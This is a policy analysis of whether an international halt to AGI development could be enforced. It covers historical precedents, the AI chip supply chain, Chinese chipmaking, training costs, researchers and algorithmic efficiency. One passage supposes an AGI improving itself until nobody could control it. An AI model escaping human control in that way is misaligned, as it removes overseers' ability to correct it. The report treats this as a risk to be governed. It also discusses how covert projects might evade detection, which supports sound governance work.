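The taboo on editing the genes of human embryos is closer to a halt. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke it in 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the practice did not spread. The work required very little that was scarce. Bourgon estimates that tens of thousands of people could do it alone, and says that those who get caught lose their funding and standing. Bourgon concludes that AI development could be halted without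 catching everybody. Governments could prevent the large training runs and rely on a similar taboo to deter much of the rest.

He Jiankui's breach affected three children, counting one born later, and any descendants they may have. It did not endanger the wider public, so the world had time to react. The temptation to edit embryos was also weak, because editing offers most parents little beyond what screening provides, and any advantage takes years to appear. He wanted recognition, so he told the world what he had done. An AGI, by contrast, might be useful to its owner on the first day, and the owner would have good reasons to keep it secret.

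### AI's commercial value

None of these technologies was expected to be as profitable as AI. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Most of the AI investment comes from private companies, which expect to earn it back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls this economic incentive the most important barrier to an agreement, because a country cannot restrict military AI without also restricting the AI that makes its economy more productive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says AI carries the extinction risk of nuclear and biological weapons, while restricting it would bring the kind of lost income that makes environmental rules unpopular.

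Commercial value does not always stop governments from restraining a technology. Nuclear power was worth a great deal, and Bourgon agrees that governments slowed it to a crawl, which he considers both a tragedy and a proof of concept. But electricity companies could burn coal and gas instead. The nearest substitute for AGI is existing AI, and a halt to further development could let companies keep selling it and earning their current profits, without the additional profits they hope for.

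A large civilian industry can make cheating harder. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022), a nuclear energy programme gives a country more of the skills needed for a bomb, but makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Similarly, a company with a profitable, lawful AI business, or a country that imports its chips, would have a lot to lose by breaking a halt. The threat of such losses would not deter a small actor that has no such business.

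### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses a thought experiment called "easy nukes" to explore how much the record of nuclear restraint depends on scarce materials. He imagines that in 1933 Szilárd discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilárd would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government might ban research in nuclear physics, but the students and professors it forced out would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Once a few cities had exploded, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people who kept the materials. Many more cities would still be lost, even in this scenario, which Bostrom calls the optimistic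 one.

The people in this story have no worse motives than people in real life. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the punishment. At one in a million, the world's eight billion people would include 8,000 who would do it. If only 10,000 specialists could build the bomb, the same rate would give about a 1% chance that at least one of them would. Scarcity therefore protects people by limiting how many are able to build the bomb.

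AGI could be hard to build, like real nuclear weapons, or easy, like hypothetical ones made from glass and batteries. If it needs thousands of specialised chips, governments can try to control those chips. If somebody finds a method that works on ordinary computers, the materials will be about as hard to control as glass and batteries. AGI could also start out hard to build and become easy. The share of capable people who would try is surely much higher than one in a million, because people can build AGI without wanting to hurt anybody, and most would expect it to do good.

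Bostrom thinks that only very intensive surveillance could protect a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make. In one illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the footage that software flags as suspicious. Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for new dangers. A halt to AGI development that required such tags might well be worse than one that some developers could evade.

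### How many breaches a halt could survive

In two more of Bostrom's scenarios, a breach is equally difficult but does very different amounts of harm. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small, bulky bomb, and most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological weapon that can kill billions. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because one successful attack would be enough.

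Restraint of nuclear weapons and embryo editing has worked only in that breaches have been few; it has not prevented them all. A halt that ends at the first success needs a far better record. Suppose that 17 independent projects illegally try to build AGI. For a 90% chance that none succeeds, each one's chance of success would have to be about 0.6%. Of the nuclear weapons programmes Bleek counted, 59% succeeded. This comparison is a little unfair, since six of the ten successful countries had their weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. But even at half that rate, the chance that all 17 projects would fail is only about 0.3%.

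Bostrom estimates that even if persuasion halved the number of people willing to cause mass destruction, this kind of risk would fall by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or many thousands to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. Halving their number prevents the catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

However, a project can break the rules of a halt without building AGI. An illegal training run that falls short, or that inspectors discover halfway through, does little harm, and a halt could survive dozens of them. The main danger is the first project to succeed, and how bad that would be depends on what the AGI can do. If it were about as capable as a skilled person and ran on a few machines under its owner's control, the authorities could seize the machines. The breach might then resemble another country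 acquiring nuclear weapons. If the owner published the weights, seizing the machines would achieve very little. If the AGI improved itself until nobody could control it, there would be no chance to correct the failure.

Most people who want a halt fear that last outcome, so by their own assumptions they should not rely on the comforting precedents. Someone who expects a milder AGI can take more comfort from them, but also has less reason to want a halt. Bourgon sees an international agreement as a way to gain 10 or 20 years. He does not expect restraint to last forever, and worries that someone with a brilliant idea might eventually build a very powerful system on four desktop computers.

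## What frontier development needs, and who controls it

Governments could restrain nuclear weapons because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and possible to track. A frontier AI developer needs chips, electricity, money, data, skilled researchers and unpublished know-how. A halt to AI development could work in a similar way only if developers cannot evade controls on at least one of these.

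Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons for regulating computing power in particular. Inspectors can detect it in large amounts, suppliers can refuse to provide it, regulators can measure it, and a few companies control key steps in producing it. These reasons also work as a test for the other inputs. Can somebody withhold the input? Can inspectors see it, and can they count it? Does a developer that is refused it have a substitute? (The question about substitutes replaces the point about concentrated production, because even a sole supplier has little power over customers who can use something else.)

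Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models because they are physical objects. The other three are information, so people can copy them without taking them away from anyone. But Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small amounts of computing power unregulated, partly to protect privacy, so the controls they propose would not apply to a person with one GPU.

### How an AI chip is made

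An AI chip is a package containing processors, which do the calculations, and memory, which supplies them with data. Making the processors requires lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines steer it through a vacuum with extremely precise mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, it is likely that no other company could.

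According to Low, Turner and Dean's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026), each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. A rival would have to replace many of those suppliers as well as ASML. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use them in commercial production until 2019.

Low and colleagues use ASML's history to estimate when China could have its own machines in large-scale commercial use. Their baseline estimate is the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), an older technology that focuses the light through water. China could move faster than this because it can learn from ASML's route and has generous state funding. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. All these estimates are for a superpower, and a small actor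 has no realistic prospect of building such machines.

TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make the processors. Scher and colleagues estimate that it makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and think that only two or three of its plants can run the process used for most AI chips. A modern chip factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and its owner also has to achieve a good yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), 45% of chips with an area of 4 cm² would work, but only 26% of those with an area of 6.65 cm². AI processors are unusually large, so an inexperienced manufacturer must throw away many of them.

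TSMC also does advanced packaging, which places processors and memory side by side on a piece of silicon that links them through thousands of tiny connections. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory chips. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Stacking and packaging are both difficult, and a late mistake can ruin expensive working parts.

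Nvidia designs most AI chips, but it is easier to replace than its suppliers. Google and AMD design competing chips, so a rule for Nvidia alone would send customers to them. Those competitors mostly depend on the same factories and memory makers, so controls on these suppliers would work better. Nvidia's main protection from competitors is its software, which is much more mature than theirs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

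Most frontier developers then rent their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI found that at the end of 2025, OpenAI mainly used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic used Google and Amazon. SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. A cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, but this step is the easiest to copy because anyone with enough chips and electricity can become a cloud company.

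A rule that names only AI developers would leave most of the world's AI hardware unrestricted. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. Even with the other leading developers included, most of it was in use elsewhere. Stopping ASML or TSMC would prevent new chips from being added to this stock but wouldn't affect the chips already in it. A firm that wanted 1,000 of them would need only one in every 20,000, and nobody knows who all the owners are.

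### China's own chips

China is building a supply chain that does not depend on these companies. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, Ascend, and increasingly relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4% for 2026, even assuming Huawei would make two million chips.

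Many of these chips still contain foreign parts. Epoch estimates that about a third use HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls tightened or smuggled in afterwards, and half use a slower type of memory. Only 240,000, or 16%, use Chinese HBM. That figure may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

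Processors may be scarce as well. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 silicon wafers a month for advanced chips in 2026, and calculated that Huawei could make millions of processors a month from no more than 20,000 of them. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both could be right if SMIC has enough capacity for Huawei but not for all fifteen companies that want it.

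Lithography will probably remain a problem for longer. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July. This does not contradict the forecast Low and colleagues had published a month before, which was for large-scale commercial use, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) presented it as an embarrassment for them. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

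China is further from making its own EUV machines. In October a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's machines needed about 250 watts for high-volume manufacturing. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the Chinese light source three to five years from mass production. China also has a prototype of a complete EUV machine, but James reports that it has not made any chips. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* put China about where ASML was fifteen years before chipmakers used EUV commercially.

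Progress elsewhere has been faster. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, DeepSeek's failure with R2 is no longer a good guide to what Chinese hardware can do.

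Whether China could break a halt depends on how many chips it has in total. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is much more useful for predicting which country will lead in AI. At 40% of peak speed, 880,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.1×10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 110 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Poor software might cut that by half or more, but would still leave dozens of runs. Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese memory would equal about 120,000 H100s, more than the largest covert state programme considered earlier. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in one year, not far below the world's current stock.

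The United States and its allies therefore cannot halt AGI development in China by controlling ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. They could slow it, but a halt would need China's agreement. If China agreed, its supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor, since it also runs through a handful of large companies. Without an agreement, China might eventually sell chips to small actors in other countries, though for now it has few to spare because its factories can barely keep up with domestic orders.

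### What the price of a training run leaves out

The cost of training a frontier model usually means the cost of the final run, which produces the model that the company releases. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided the money they spent on computing power for research and development:

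| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The percentages spent on final runs have wide error bars, because Denain and Wu had to estimate what the runs cost. They are also percentages of money spent, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the difference between the two is probably smaller in FLOP.

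None of these figures includes the compute used to serve users. The best published comparison is Anthropic's projected spending for 2025, which Epoch AI took from press reports. Anthropic was projected to spend about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. If its final training runs took the same share of R&D compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, they would account for about 6% of its total compute spending, experiments and other research for 54%, and serving users for 40%.

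A small actor working in secret would have no customers to serve, but it would still need to run experiments. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Renting the chips at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume would cost roughly $100 million to $200 million. Total R&D spending, including experiments, would be $1 billion to $2 billion if the actor divided it as OpenAI did, or about $460 million to $920 million if it followed MiniMax's split.

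These totals may overstate what a newcomer would need if it copied existing methods. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the frontier can learn which methods work and skip many of the experiments. The high share that MiniMax spent on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to tell. Some of OpenAI's research spending also went towards later models, so not all of it was necessary for the models released in that period.

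On the other hand, a newcomer can copy only what others have already done. If AGI requires methods that no frontier developer has found, the small actor will have to pay to find them. This research can become more expensive even as the final training run becomes cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI reports that the company's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

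### Whether researchers are a second bottleneck

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. They added up the contributors named in publications on six leading models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The total was 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

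These figures mostly count people who already do the work, and many others could learn it. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban might make some of them less willing to learn. But it would force frontier developers to dismiss thousands of experts, some of whom might accept an offer from a secret project. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

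A small project would not need thousands of researchers. The paper on the near-frontier model DeepSeek-V3 has 199 authors, and the one on Kimi K2, another Chinese model, has 168. A mid-sized firm could employ that many people. Hiring them secretly would be harder, because colleagues would notice if dozens of well-known researchers disappeared from public life, and each recruit could report the project. Finding enough researchers is therefore an obstacle for a secret project today, especially one that needs new ideas as well as competent engineering.

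AI is weakening the bottleneck in people. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though they cannot yet design their successors without human help. If they learn to, an actor with enough chips could run thousands of artificial researchers, which would be another reason to control chips. A small actor would also need access to such a model, and could run fewer copies of it than a large company.

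Researchers also have unpublished know-how, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a very large training run stable. Companies can keep some of this secret for a while, but employees change jobs, rumours spread, and competitors can study a finished model's behaviour. Denain and Wu add that just learning that something is possible helps others focus their efforts. Governments cannot measure this knowledge by inspection or take it back once it has spread. Chipmaking know-how is harder to acquire because engineers need factories and suppliers to practise with.

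### Electricity, money and data

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, says that an AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. A data centre with several hundred thousand chips needs as much as a small city. Satellites can see such a building, the heat it gives off and the power lines leading to it. Generators on the site would remove the need for power lines, but they need fuel. The same source calculates that 10,000 chips would use about one tanker of diesel a day and 200,000 would use twenty tankers. Twenty tankers a day would be hard to explain, but one might attract little attention at a military base that already received regular deliveries. A firm with 1,000 chips would use about as much power as 1,000 homes, which is normal for a factory.

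Tracking electricity use is therefore a good way to find large projects, but governments would struggle to stop small ones by cutting off their power. They could disconnect a data centre that they had found, but they cannot stop a developer from buying a generator or solar panels.

Money also limits small actors more than large ones. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. No hobbyist can raise that much, and banks can report suspicious payments for chips. But a state can fund a secret programme from its own budget, and many investors could afford 1,000 H100s. Financial controls are most useful when what the money would buy is also scarce, because wealth brings a buyer little closer to AGI if every chip supplier refuses to sell.

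Data is the hardest input to withhold. Much of the text that developers train on is public, and many people already have copies. Companies have valuable private data, including records of how people use their products, but a newcomer can buy other data or generate its own with an existing model. Generating data takes computing power, so a project that is short of data needs more chips.

### Which controls would hold

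Ranked by how well control of them would hold against a determined developer, from best to worst, the inputs are:

| Input | Can somebody withhold it? | Can inspectors see and count it? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New ones, yes | Yes in large clusters, with difficulty in small ones | None for a frontier-scale run |
| Electricity | Only at sites already found | Yes at large sites | Many sources of power |
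| Researchers | Partly, through law and job offers | Roughly | AI systems, increasingly |
| Money | From companies, but not from states | Partly | Many sources of funds |
| Know-how | For a while | No | Copying or rediscovery |
| Data | Hardly at all | No | Public and artificial data |

Chips rank far above the other inputs. Electricity ranks slightly above researchers because a very large data centre cannot avoid using a lot of it, however loyal its staff are. For a firm with 1,000 chips, researchers rank above electricity, since the firm's electricity use looks ordinary but its employees might still talk.

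This ranking applies to projects that need thousands of chips. If better methods reduced the requirement to 16, chips would be much harder to control, because a developer could buy them second-hand and run them in an ordinary building. Researchers might then become the scarcest input, unless AI systems could already do their work. A Chinese supply chain that sold freely abroad would also make chips harder to withhold, but Chinese production is unlikely to be large enough for that before the 2030s. The computing power needed for a given capability has been falling on a much shorter timescale.

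## How fast the compute needed falls, and whether a halt would slow it

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to chips that do more calculation per dollar and to algorithmic progress, in which researchers find methods that need less calculation to reach the same result.

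AI algorithms have improved faster than chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a factor of 1.3. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year, and Barnett puts the factor for language models at about 3.

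The two causes multiply, so with chips improving by a factor of 1.3 a year and methods by a factor of 3, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, or about 900 in five years. The think tank CNAS similarly projected a thousandfold fall in five years.

A halt that controlled ASML and TSMC would stop chips from getting cheaper and would probably make them more expensive. But it wouldn't stop people from using better methods, because anyone who reads about one can use it on chips they already own. Algorithmic progress is therefore the main reason to expect that small actors will eventually be able to do what only large ones can do now.

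### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

In a simple model by Pilz and colleagues, a developer who spends i dollars gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the methods available. Performance is therefore f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions rise over time.

As the compute needed falls, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the leaders use the same improvements to move ahead (the performance effect).

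Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^24. A dangerous capability would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and that requirement falls tenfold a year. The leader reaches the capability after two years and the follower after four. In year four the leader still trains with a hundred times as much compute and has a better model. That is valuable if the two are competing for customers, but it does not prevent the follower from having the dangerous capability.

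A better model can still help with defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a leading developer, which could use its model to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They warn that in other fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model would not help much.

The follower's delay is ln(R)/ln(k) years, where R is the ratio between the two actors' compute and k is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. A hundredfold disadvantage delays the follower by 4.2 years when k is 3 and 2.6 years when k is 6. Faster progress therefore leaves less time to prepare between when a capability first appears and when it spreads. The delay grows if the leader keeps increasing its spending, as leaders have done, and shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have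 been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can be far ahead at that task.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the largest developers, and that overseeing those developers can address the worst risks "at least for a time". A halt that bound only those developers would undermine this conclusion. Their models would stop improving while others caught up, so eventually an actor not covered by the halt would be the first to reach a new capability, and nobody would have a stronger model to defend against it. How soon that happened would depend on how fast methods kept improving without the large companies.

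### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Barnett's factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation relating how well each model predicted text to its size, training data and year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to falling by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

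The factor of 3 describes past progress, and it leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training today, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The factor is based on text prediction, which measures pretraining, the first stage. As Kaplan points out, such a measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a factor of about 6 from what models can do. No single test can compare models many years apart, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combined many tests in a statistical model that puts each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty on one scale. Models that took several of the same tests link the old tests to the new ones. Researchers can then compare how much compute an older and a newer model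 needed to reach the same score. The result includes gains from reinforcement learning and may include gains from better training data, some of which developers get from stronger models.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions industry rumours of higher gains, tenfold a year. He guesses that companies get this figure by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model, then dividing that by the compute the new model actually used.

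Kaplan wrote in his article that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which supports the view that methods have improved quickly. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

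Other developers may need more compute than Anthropic for the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

### From 10^26 FLOP to sixteen chips

Sixteen H100s running for a year deliver about 2×10^23 FLOP, and a 10^26 FLOP training run needs 500 times as much. If the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, a year on those GPUs will be enough after ln(500)/ln(k) years. The table gives the wait for actors of three sizes. It includes a factor of 60, far above the estimates just described, to show how much the wait depends on the rate.

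| Actor | Fall needed | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm with 1,000 H100s | 8-fold | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| A group with 16 H100s | 500-fold | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| One person with one H100 | 8,000-fold | 8.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

These waits come before the training run, which takes another year. An actor that replaced its chips as prices fell would wait somewhat less. If it kept $500,000 worth of chips, improving 1.3-fold a year, it would wait 4.6 years instead of 5.7.

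The group would only be matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026, and that model may not be AGI. If AGI would take a hundred times more compute with 2026 methods, the group would have to wait another 4.2 years if the compute needed falls 3× a year, 2.6 years if it falls 6×, or 1.1 years if it falls 60×.

backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would allow researchers to publish algorithmic progress because inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to exploit it. If 10^26 FLOP is already enough for a frontier model, the unmonitored chips could become dangerous much sooner than Plan A assumes.

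A legal limit on training compute also becomes looser each year unless somebody lowers it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run at the limit after five years would match one that used 243 times as much compute when the rule began. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could already miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead since June.

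All of these waits are based on progress continuing at its historical rate. During a halt, many of the people and chips responsible for that progress would no longer be working on it.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. In his hypothetical example, this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

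*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) starts from an estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In tests on small models, the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute.

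Their result suggests that methods for small models have improved much more slowly than the usual estimates imply. A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a group with 16 H100s would wait about 15 years for the compute needed to fall 500-fold. The wait would probably be shorter, because the group should get some of the gains that depend on scale, though fewer than a frontier developer would. Its run of 2×10^23 FLOP would be far larger than the small experiments and close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

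Davidson is less worried that scale distorts the estimates. He considers a company whose methods improve while its training compute stays the same. In his example, the usual calculation gives a yearly gain of about 3.3-fold, while comparing old and new methods at the old scale gives 2.5-fold. He expects the difference to be small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their compute has grown much. But he is considering developers that already have frontier-scale compute, and a small actor has to make the same methods work with hundreds of times less.

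An innovation that works best at large scale strengthens the performance effect more than the access effect. A halt on large training runs would make such innovations harder to discover, since nobody could test them at full scale. Researchers would still look for methods that work on small systems, and might put more effort into this than they do now.

### The compute behind past innovations

Barnett tried to find out how much compute researchers need to discover better methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

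Many of the experiments used very little compute. Training all the models for the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now do in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a way to divide a large model among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

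Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. Capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett counts only experiments that researchers published, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that a method still works at scale. The count therefore understates how much compute discovery took. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so some innovations that exceeded the caps might have been possible within them. The sample also excludes secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all innovations in reinforcement learning.

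Discovering innovations also takes more and more compute. Among those that used a meaningful amount, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues until 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A firm with 1,000 H100s could do the calculations in a month, while the group with 16 would need five years. A strict cap might therefore slow future progress more than it would have slowed past progress.

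Some of the advances on Barnett's list came from universities. Researchers at the University of Freiburg developed AdamW, a widely used rule for adjusting a model's weights, and researchers at Stanford led the work on FlashAttention, which reduces the time chips spend moving data. Unless governments also restricted research, universities could continue such work during a halt on the large companies, and anyone could use what they published.

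But the large companies now keep many of their best methods secret. When the non-profit METR investigated the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right about the value of its secrets, small actors do not get all of the progress that Anthropic's figures reflect.

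### DeepSeek as a test case

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about $5.6 million. Many people took this as proof that a small company could match the leaders for a few million dollars.

According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, priced at $2 per hour of chip use. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and weaker versions made for China. If so, the final run used about 4% of those chips. DeepSeek is much smaller than OpenAI, but it has far more chips than a firm with 1,000 H100s, let alone a group with 16.

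In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly what the existing trend predicted. He said that costs normally fall about fourfold a year and that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and in his view better model. A fourfold fall from $30 million, for example, gives $7.5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. Amodei was defending export controls and DeepSeek is a competitor, so he had an interest in making V3 look ordinary, but his arithmetic is reasonable.

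A model that is on trend is still a problem for a halt, because it means a developer outside the leading American companies could use general progress to build a near-frontier model within about a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek itself puts its later model, V4, three to six months behind the frontier.

It is less clear how well DeepSeek would do without leading developers to follow. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3, and he thinks even that count overstates its contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work. Five is still a respectable number for a company with limited access to chips. A halt that did not apply to DeepSeek would deprive it of new work to imitate but leave it with thousands of chips and people who know how to use them.

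### AI that does AI research

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. For 11 weeks between August and October, a small team reviewed data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

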